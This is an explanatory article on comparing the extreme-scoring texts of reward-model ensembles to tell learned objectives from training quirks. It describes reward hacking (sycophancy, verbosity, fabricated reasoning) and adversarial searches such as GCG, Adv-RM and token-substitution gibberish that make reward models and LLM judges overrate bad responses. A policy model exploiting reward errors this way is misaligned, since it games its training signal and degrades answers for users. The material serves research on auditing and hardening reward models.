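# Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring texts of several reward models to tell shared objectives from quirks

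## Reward models, ensembles and what agreement is supposed to show

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Language model developers use these scores when asking a person every time would cost too much. Nobody writes down the scoring rule, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what a reward model has learned to favour.

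One such experiment looks for extreme texts, the responses that a reward model scores highest or lowest among all those searched. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens rank near the top because the model learned from human judgments to score them highly, and others because of chance events in training. A single model's list is not enough to tell which are which. Comparing the lists of an ensemble, a set of reward models (its members) trained separately for the same task, seems to offer a way to do so, since the lists will overlap in some places and differ in others.

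### From preference pairs to scores

Training starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled. The label can come from a human rater. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard recipe in which it can also come from an automatic check or another language model. The network begins as a pretrained language model, called the base model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head" that outputs one number, then fine-tune the network on the pairs.

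Raters supply choices and no scores, so training needs a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ is

p(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

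loss = log(1 + e^(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen))).

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the network ranks it correctly by two points, and 2.13 if the network ranks it wrongly by two points.

The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x doesn't change how well the model fits, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. Two reward models might give the same response a 4 and a −1 and still rank the responses to each prompt identically. Comparing raw scores across models therefore requires fixing the constant first. Eisenstein and colleagues do this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. Comparing ranks instead of scores also avoids the problem.

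In what follows, a reward model "prefers" one text to another when it gives it the higher score. The word implies nothing more.

### What happens when someone optimises the score

The scores have several uses. Developers filter training data with them. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from a language model, the policy, and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the policy itself to raise the score, with a charge for straying from where it started:

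maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_start).

The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by e^(β·r(x, y)), with β = 1/λ, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. At β = 1, if one response scores five points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 148. The top of the score range therefore has a disproportionate influence on what the policy writes, which is the practical reason to care about extreme texts.

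A reward model's score has the least support at the high end. The preference pairs cover a limited range of texts, and optimisation moves the policy towards responses that score higher than anything in that range, where the score is an extrapolation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe how the learned score usually keeps climbing, while quality as people would judge it improves for a time and then often declines. When a policy gains score by exploiting the reward model's errors, this is called reward hacking. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists verbosity, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please) and fabricated reasoning among its forms. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise lists length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy as attributes that reward models may still favour.

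Reward models can also make odder errors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. Engineers traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs for the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this preference, and the habit spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. Comparing the signal with a second one, trained separately for the same style, could show whether both had the preference.

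### Many scoring functions fit the same data

Underspecification is a general reason to expect separately trained reward models to differ at the extremes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

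Suppose a toy reward model scores a response as a × correctness + b × length, and in every preference pair the chosen response is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the rejected one. The loss then depends only on a + b, so a model with a = 3 and b = 0 fits exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 3. Testing on more pairs of the same sort will never distinguish the two models, but testing on a long, wrong answer will, because it scores zero under the first model and high under the second.

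Something other than the data must determine which solution training finds. One candidate is the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures identical except for the seed could produce predictors that rely on different shortcuts. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models built on the language model T5, which were similarly accurate on familiar data but scored optimised texts differently.

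Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and had each score the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely. They attribute the variation partly to the small size of preference datasets, typically hundreds of thousands of pairs, and partly to the randomness of a short training run. Some of the variation could also come from the free constant C(x), so different scores for a single response are weaker evidence of disagreement than a reversed ranking would be.

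The base model also affects a reward model's scores. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the "greatest thing ever" question, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The preference data presumably contained little that bears on the question, so the difference came from the base models rather than from an error in either reward model.

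### Three ways to build an ensemble

Ensembles differ in how much their members have in common before the preference data come in.

In a **finetune ensemble**, all members share one pretrained model and are fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, differing only in the random seed. Coste and colleagues build theirs this way, usually with five members. The seed changes the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the examples. This method saves compute because it requires no new pretraining, but every member starts with whatever the base model picked up in pretraining.

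The members of a **pretrain ensemble** start from models pretrained with different seeds, which give each model different initial weights and a different sample of text. The models share an architecture, and their samples come from the same body of text. Building the ensemble requires several pretraining runs instead of one.

A **cross-family ensemble** has members built on different base model families, such as Llama and Gemma, which differ in architecture, pretraining text and vocabulary. Researchers often assemble one from published reward models, whose preference data may also differ, which makes it harder to tell whether the base model caused a difference in scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five published reward models on school mathematics problems. An older one, built on the base model DeBERTa, rewarded padded answers, while several newer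 ones penalised them, even when the padded answer was correct and the shorter one wrong. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove a bias towards long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Someone who saw only the scores might mistake the difference for an accident of training.

Reward models from different developers can still share a base model family. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models.

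### The two premises and the four cases

Comparing the extreme texts of an ensemble is supposed to sort what the data taught from what crept in by chance. The inference has two premises:

1. What independently trained members all prefer comes from the objective that the preference data taught.
2. A quirk, meaning a preference that one member has and the others lack, is an accident of that member's training.

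Suppose each of the five reward models in an ensemble has a 0.1 probability of acquiring a particular preference by accident, independently of the others. The probability that all five acquire it this way is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A preference that all five share therefore almost certainly has a common cause, and the preference data are the obvious candidate. This calculation holds only if the accidents are independent, and Eisenstein and colleagues state the corresponding condition for ensembles in general as "the assumption that different models will have different errors".

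Engineers already use this reasoning when they train policies. Coste and colleagues test a rule that takes the lowest score from any reward model in the ensemble, which is safe as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. Another of their rules takes the average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance between models, so a policy loses reward for texts on which the models disagree. Comparing extreme texts applies the same idea to diagnosing reward models.

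The members' scores can show whether they share a preference, but not whether the people whose judgments the reward model should reproduce intended it. A preference can therefore be shared and intended, shared but unintended, intended but not shared, or neither.

| | People would endorse the preference | People would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **All members have it** | A correct answer beats a wrong one | A wrong answer stated flatly beats the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" |
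| **One member has it** | "Red" and "green" count as equally good colours of the rainbow | "Sports bra" is the greatest thing there is |

Agreement and disagreement among reward models are sometimes easy to interpret. If every model in an ensemble scores correct answers above wrong ones, the agreement reflects what the raters wanted. In a 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, ten reward models ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a public ranking website. Five ranked "unconditional love" first, while one chose "sports bra", and it is hard to believe that any rater meant to teach that.

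The preference for unhedged wrong answers is a shared error, meaning that all members have it and people would reject it. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one, although their base models came from three different families. Attaching the hedge to the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Under the first premise, this preference would count as part of the objective.

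Ensemble members can share an error because their training data are misleading or because they inherited it from a common base model. As an example of misleading data, D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining with a new seed would probably not remove this reliance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that members' scores and their disagreement cannot identify a shared error, whatever its source, without outside evidence or further assumptions.

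The rainbow example raises the opposite problem. "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score them about equally and above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues included a set of such questions, called Ties, in their benchmark. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), five reward models that differed only in their seed had nearly the same overall benchmark score, with a standard deviation of 0.011, but on Ties the standard deviation was 0.072. Across five runs with the same seed, the Ties standard deviation was only 0.008, so most of the spread came from the seed. These results show that some members learned a skill better than others, which is a milder difference than a preference that only one member has. But if only one member of an ensemble learned to score the seven colours evenly, the second premise would class that as an accident, and a developer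 who trusted the premise would discard the only member that had learned what was intended.

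## Finding texts with extreme scores, and texts on which two models disagree

Nobody can score every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ different responses of ten tokens. Researchers looking for extreme texts therefore either limit themselves to very short responses or search a tiny share of the longer ones. A comparison of reward models will miss any preference that appears only in texts the search never reached.

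### Scoring every one-token answer

In their 2025 search, Christian and colleagues asked for one-word answers so that they could score every token in a reward model's vocabulary. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Gemma. The vocabularies contain words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of computer code, emoji, whitespace and control tokens, so the search covers many responses that no rater is likely to have seen.

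If "LOVE" comes first in a complete ranking, then no other single token scores higher, which no other method here can establish. The ten rankings in the study differed a great deal, and none of those differences can be due to a search that stopped too early.

Christian and colleagues also tried to infer preferences from fine-tuned language models, using the first words to which the models gave the highest probability. Common openers such as "The" and "A" dominated those lists, so the reward scores were more informative.

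Scoring every one-token answer misses tone, reasoning, hedging and most formatting, which need more than one token. Scoring every two-token answer would already require 16 billion scores for Llama 3. Researchers can score a fixed list of longer candidates instead, but then they can find only what the list contains.

### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) can search longer strings. Its inventors used it to find text that makes a language model break its safety rules. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes the procedure, which goes as follows:

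1. Start from an arbitrary string with a fixed number of tokens, such as a row of x's.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token. This gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement would help.
3. Keep the most promising replacements for each position.
4. Run the network on these candidates, keep the string with the lowest loss, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient describes very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large one.

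Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to reward models by using a loss based on the reward, so the same routine can push the score up or down. They ran it on a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In the exhaustive search, this model's highest-scoring single token for "the greatest thing ever" was "LOVE", at about 4.6. GCG found "\*\* LOVE \*\*" at 9.0 and "\*\* LIFE." at 9.4. Double asterisks mark bold type in Markdown, so adding formatting roughly doubled the score, an effect the exhaustive search could not show because it tested only single tokens.

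Longer searches produced strings that read like fragments of a friendly answer. For "What is the best thing ever?", the highest-scoring string was "Ultimate answer & undervalued: \*\* authentic Love.\*\* Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.7. For the worst thing ever, a search found "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. \*\* This famous response WINS!", which scored 7.5. The lowest-scoring strings were mostly code fragments, with scores as low as −17.

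These strings suggest that warmth, bold type and remarks about subjectivity raise the reward model's score even when the words don't form a sentence. They are weaker evidence about what a trained policy would write, because a policy that starts from a language model and is trained with a KL penalty is unlikely to produce them.

GCG never adds or removes tokens, so its result is always as many tokens long as the starting string. It can also stop at a string that no single swap improves, even if much better strings exist. For the best-thing question, starting from a row of x's led to the string that scored 9.7, while starting from an ordinary sentence about subjectivity led to a different string that scored 9.3. GCG also needs the reward model's weights, so it can't be used on models available only through a scoring service.

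Some researchers have tried to make the results more readable. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to look for the best available trade-offs between fluency and the activation of a chosen feature inside a language model. *ADAPT* (2026), which also searches for texts that activate internal features, tested a version of GCG with the loss

loss = −(activation) + λ · (average surprise of each token to a language model).

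A larger λ makes the text more fluent but lowers its activation. With λ = 1, the penalty did not significantly change how interpretable human raters found the results. Fluent strings may therefore not be much easier to learn from than garbled ones, though nobody has shown that the same result holds for reward models.

Another option is to build the text from left to right. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a policy that writes good responses. At each step they choose among the policy's most probable next tokens, favouring a low score from the reward model and a high probability under the policy. The result should be a good response with an undeservedly low score. To find bad responses with high scores, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and favour high scores instead. The method needs no second reward model because the choice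 of policy determines whether the response is expected to be good or bad. Its weakness is that it scores unfinished responses, although reward models are trained on finished ones.

### Sampling from a policy and training one

A researcher can also use best-of-n sampling to search for both high-scoring and low-scoring texts. These texts are as fluent as the policy's usual output because they are ordinary samples from it.

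A formula gives the distance that this selection puts between the chosen texts and the policy's usual ones:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance, in nats because the logarithm is natural, is 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000, the largest value tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n stays close to the policy and misses what the policy rarely writes. If a kind of response turns up once in a million samples, the chance of seeing it among 60,000 is about 6%.

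Reinforcement learning goes further because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the distance from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a far larger distance for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

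A larger KL distance does not necessarily mean a more extreme score. Gao and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the preference data and to judge the results. Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n to make the same progress. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward scores rather than at equal KL, the gold scores were much more alike.

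The amount of preference data limits how far a search can go and still find better texts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the gain in true quality over the starting policy:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K),

where M is the number of preference pairs and K the KL distance allowed. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their largest dataset had 300,000 pairs, for which log M is 12.6. Beyond roughly that many nats, a search can keep raising the score, but the data no longer help it tell good texts from bad ones. The limit comes sooner if few of the pairs bear on the prompt. Best-of-n would need about 800,000 samples per prompt to get there.

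Even a policy trained without any penalty usually keeps writing recognisable language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They had a language model write a response, then used a fixed table to replace every token with another. The reward model scored the resulting gibberish, and reinforcement learning trained the language model on that score.

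The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2. Answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.48 on average. With a table that shuffled the vocabulary at random, the gibberish averaged 43.78, and all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second kind of table gave an average of 33.64. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42, so nonsense does not score well in general, and the high scores came from particular patterns found through training. This reward model gives its highest scores to texts far from any that best-of-n would sample.

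A weakness of policy training is that its responses become less varied. Once one kind of response scores well, the updates make it more common and the alternatives rarer. A single run can return thousands of texts that all reflect the same one or two preferences of the reward model, often for a particular format.

| Method | Coverage | Fluency | Distance from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single token | Complete, but only for one-token answers | Too short to judge | Includes code fragments and control tokens |
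| GCG | Strings of one length, near a path from the starting string | Poor, unless the loss includes a fluency term | No built-in limit |
| Best-of-n | Whatever the policy writes at least about once in n samples | Same as the policy's | About 10 nats at n = 60,000 |
| Policy training | A few kinds of text, pursued a long way | Usually readable, unless a table replaces the tokens | Large, unless a KL penalty holds it back |

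### Searching for disagreement

All four methods search for texts that one reward model scores extremely high or low, but a text may deserve its score. Someone interested in quirks can instead search for texts on which two models disagree.

Vision researchers used this idea before anyone applied it to reward models. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) tested which of nine neural networks for recognizing handwritten digits best matched human perception. Ordinary test images were little help because all the networks classified most of them correctly. So the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the image until one network detected, say, a 7 and no 3, while another detected a 3 and no 7. They scored each image by the smaller of the two networks' confidences, so an image counted as controversial only if both networks were confident in their conflicting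 answers.

At least one network must be wrong about such an image, whatever the right answer is, so the search needs no labels and people have to judge only the finished images. Thirty people rated 720 of them, along with 100 ordinary digits. When both networks were standard classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. When a standard classifier was paired with a network that models how each digit is drawn, people usually saw the digit that the second network had detected.

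*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to text by comparing which of two sentences nine language models rate as more probable. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models tended to agree. The researchers then replaced words in natural sentences so that one model rated the new sentence less probable than the original and another did not. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which ELECTRA rated at least as probable as the original and GPT-2 rated much less probable. People tended to prefer the original sentences, even when the strongest models had rated the altered versions at least as probable.

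### How Adv-RM sets up the search

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a policy to write responses that a target reward model, R₁, scores highly and a second reward model, R₂, does not. Adv-RM rescales both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Their first formulation was to maximise the standard deviation of the models' scores, on condition that R₁(x, y) > T(x). The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary policy's responses to the prompt. With two models, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between their scores. The trouble is that a large gap can arise in several ways, as these invented scores show (with T = 0):

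| Text | R₁ | R₂ | Gap | R₁ − 10·R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that both score highly, R₁ more so | 6 | 3 | 3 | −24 |
| Bad answer that only R₁ overrates | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| Bad answer that R₂ overrates much more than R₁ | 1 | 4 | 3 | −39 |
| Bad answer that both overrate equally | 5 | 5 | 0 | −45 |

The gap is the same in the first three rows, although only the second is a quirk of R₁. Bukharin and colleagues were concerned about the first row, where both models score the text highly and disagree only about how highly. They replaced the standard deviation with a different objective:

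maximise R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x).

They tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With these weights, a low score from R₂ counts for far more than an especially high one from R₁, so the second row easily scores highest. The threshold is still needed because without it, a text that scored −5 on R₁ and −6 on R₂ would get −5 + 60 = 55 at λ = 10, although neither model overrated it.

In training, a response that passes the threshold earns R₁ − λ·R₂. A response that fails earns R₁ minus a large constant, so the policy still gains by moving towards the threshold. The policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and writes four responses to each prompt per update.

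A filter then selects from everything the policy wrote during training. It keeps a response if the response passes the threshold and its value of R₁ − λ·R₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for an ordinary policy's responses. If the ordinary policy's values follow a normal distribution, about one in 40 of its responses would pass this second test.

### What Adv-RM found

In their main test, Bukharin and colleagues used a gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, so that they could check every result. They used it to label a preference dataset, then trained two reward models on that dataset from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data, so they form a two-member finetune ensemble.

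An attack met the standard criterion for success if R₁ preferred one response to another and the gold model had the opposite preference. The strict criterion required the response to score above average with R₁ and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. Adv-RM met both criteria every time on held-out prompts. On training prompts, it met the standard criterion 99% of the time and the strict one 93% of the time.

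The alternatives did much worse. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 19% of held-out prompts by the standard criterion and 0% by the strict one. Rewriting responses in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, never worked. A policy trained on R₁ alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, succeeded 8% of the time by the standard criterion and 1% by the strict one. Its responses were often good answers with minor oddities such as too much formatting. Adding a second model that differed only in its seed therefore revealed many clear errors in this setting, where maximising one model's score had revealed few.

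Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Strict success fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold. The drop with equal weights supports abandoning the plain gap, since most of the method's success came from requiring a low score from R₂.

They then attacked three large public reward models. No gold model exists for these, so four people and two language models judged whether the reward model had given the worse response the higher score. The people judged 50 examples per method.

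| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | TextFooler, judged by people | Policy trained on target alone, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model rewarded responses without punctuation. Llama 405B, the judge, often agreed with the 70B Nemotron model's scores where people did not. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial texts may also fool language model judges. The judge and this target both come from the Llama family, which may also have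 contributed to their agreement, but the experiment cannot show whether it did.

These weaknesses look like quirks, and a transfer test partly supports this. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. The lack of transfer from the 340B Nemotron model to the 70B one follows from the design, because the 70B model served as R₂ in the attack on the 340B model and the search had already discarded any text that the 70B model scored highly. The lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B model is better evidence, because the attack on the 70B model used an in-house reward model as R₂.

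To remove the weaknesses, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to the preference data, each as the rejected member of a pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working. Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones, although their best quality was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

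### When disagreement says something about quality

A gap between two reward models' scores sometimes signals a poor response, but not always. In the gold-model experiment, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05 among responses from an ordinary policy and −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy. Squaring these correlations shows that disagreement accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in quality in the first set and 49% in the second. R₁ scored the two sets similarly, so its scores alone would not have revealed which set was worse.

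By this point in the paper, "disagreement" means R₁ − λ·R₂, no longer the standard deviation. A high value therefore mostly means that R₂ gave a low score, and the −0.70 correlation partly reflects R₂ correctly scoring bad texts that R₁ overrates. The adversarial set also contains much larger disagreements than the ordinary set, and a wider range tends to strengthen a correlation.

Even with both qualifications, a small difference between two members of an ensemble on an ordinary response is mostly noise and doesn't need an explanation. If they differ far more than they ever do on ordinary responses, the text is probably bad and the member with the high score is probably wrong. This is a reason to compare any gap with the usual spread, as the 1.96 filter does. It is also a reason against subtracting a penalty for disagreement throughout policy training, as one rule tested by Coste and colleagues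 does, because the penalty would be close to random for ordinary responses.

R₁ − λ·R₂ can also be high because R₂ underrates a good text, which could happen if only R₁ learned something the raters wanted. Scoring with the gold model turned up few such cases, presumably because most texts far from ordinary writing are bad answers. With two models and no gold score, a researcher would have to read the texts to tell which model is wrong.

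### Texts that both models overrate

The last row of the table of invented scores shows a kind of error the method misses. Both models give the bad answer a 5, so it earns −45 and training steers the policy away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a response if all the reward models wrongly score it highly. The work on controversial stimuli has the same gap, and Golan and colleagues left failures common to all their language models to future research. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that a shared error produces little disagreement, however harmful it is. Raising λ or searching for longer doesn't help, because the objective ranks these texts last.

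The 100% success rate on held-out prompts measures only how often the texts that Adv-RM produced were bad, so it gives no information about errors of this kind or about what share of R₁'s errors Adv-RM found. The gold model might also have missed some shared errors, since it and both reward models were built on Llama 3.1.

Finding texts that all members score highly takes a different objective, such as

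maximise min(R₁(x, y), R₂(x, y), …, R_K(x, y)).

On the invented scores, the joint search ranks the shared error first, with 5, the good answer second, with 3, and the quirk of R₁ last, with −2. It can therefore find the texts that the contrast search avoids, but it returns both good answers and shared errors, and the scores do not distinguish one from the other.

The contrast search takes more compute as an ensemble grows, because it compares one target with one other model at a time. Covering every ordered pair in an ensemble of five would take 20 searches, or 3,840 GPU-hours if each took the 192 that Bukharin and colleagues needed to train one adversarial policy. A joint search covers all five members in one run. A less compute-intensive way to look for quirks is to find each member's extreme texts separately and have the other members score them.

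## Comparing the extreme texts of several models

Cross-scoring means giving the extreme texts of one member to the other members and recording their scores. The scores need a common scale first.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. In Christian and colleagues' 2025 study of ten reward models, the average score over tokens common to the models' vocabularies ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. Two versions of one Skywork reward model, both built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, averaged −30.4 and −9.3.

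The spread of scores also differs between models, with standard deviations in the study ranging from below 0.04 to 3.5. The training loss should roughly fix the spread, since doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities. Different training methods may be one reason for the variation. ArmoRM, which has the narrowest spread, learns to score several aspects of a response separately.

Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty during training that fixes the constant, but this doesn't help with a reward model that someone else has already trained. The penalty also does little to control the spread, and it acts only on prompts in the training data, so the constant could still drift on unusual prompts.

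For finished models, the usual remedy is the rescaling that Adv-RM uses, which turns each score into a z-score:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among responses when scorers disagree, computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each prompt and each reward model. This removes the constant that a model can add to all its scores for a prompt, but it requires having all the candidate responses in advance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* computes the mean and standard deviation from texts that aren't used in the search, because extreme texts would widen the standard deviation and shrink their own z-scores. The same paper shows that rescaling each model once, over all prompts together, can leave its prompt constants in place. Both problems can be avoided by having every model score a set of ordinary responses to each prompt and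 computing the mean and standard deviation from those scores.

Z-scores correct for differences in the mean and spread of models' scores, but not in the shape of their distributions. All ten models in the 2025 study had a longer tail of high scores than of low ones, with skewness between 0.07 and 1.76, so a z-score of 3 is rarer for some models than for others. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest in the paper's dataset became 0 and the highest became 1. With that method, a single outlier can change the rescaled scores of all the other responses.

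Converting scores to ranks removes differences between models in the constant, spread and shape of their scores, but it also discards how far apart the scores are. The top two tokens are one rank apart whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 5. For the same reason, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out, ranks alone don't justify adding or averaging across models. Ties are a smaller problem. One model in the ten-model study gave exactly 3.922 to four of its top 20 tokens, so any order among those four is arbitrary.

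Ranks are also comparable only if the models ranked the same texts. Gemma's vocabulary is twice the size of Llama 3's, so Christian and colleagues published a second set of lists restricted to tokens that both vocabularies contain. The restriction removes one of the more promising candidates for a quirk, "sonder", which was among the ten highest tokens on the smallest Gemma-based model's full list. A writer coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring words and phrases as text, since each model can split any text into its own tokens, though a word that is one token for one model may then be three or four for another.

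### From lists to patterns

A full comparison goes as follows:

1. Choose the prompts and collect ordinary responses to each. Have every member score them, which gives the means and standard deviations for the z-scores and shows how closely the members usually agree.
2. Search for the highest- and lowest-scoring texts of each member separately, with the same method and the same amount of computation.
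3. Pool these texts and have every member score all of them. The result is a table with a row for each text and a column for each member.
4. Measure how far the members' top and bottom lists overlap, and how well their rankings correlate.
5. Sort the texts by pattern: extreme for every member, extreme for the members with one base model, or extreme for a single member.

Two random lists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would share 0.004 tokens on average (20²/100,000), so almost any overlap beats chance. But the number of shared tokens can overstate how much two models agree, because vocabularies list a word several times, with different capitals and with or without a leading space. The 20 highest tokens of the smallest Gemma-based model are variants of seven words. On the restricted lists, that model and a Llama-based one by the same developer share six of their top 20 tokens, all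 variants of "love" and "life". Merging the variants before counting gives a fairer figure.

For correlation, Christian and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares how two models order each pair of texts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means two models order 75% of pairs the same way.

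A τ for the whole vocabulary barely reflects agreement at the extremes. In a list of 100,000 tokens, only about 0.2% of pairs include a token from the top 100, so two models could have quite different highest-scoring tokens and still correlate well. One solution is to compute τ separately for the top and the bottom. Another is to use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the first places on a list. Christian and colleagues repeated their comparison of the ten models with rank-biased overlap and got very similar results.

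Pooling prompts distorts correlations in a different way. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a language model's scores with reference labels for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the pooled correlation came from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The free constant in reward models' scores adds to this distortion, so correlations should be computed separately for each prompt.

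Even then, a single number for how similar two models are can leave out a lot, so it is still necessary to read the texts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) splits each language model's preferences into several orderings. Some pairs of models had similar overall rankings but some conflicting component orderings, and other pairs had dissimilar overall rankings but some matching components.

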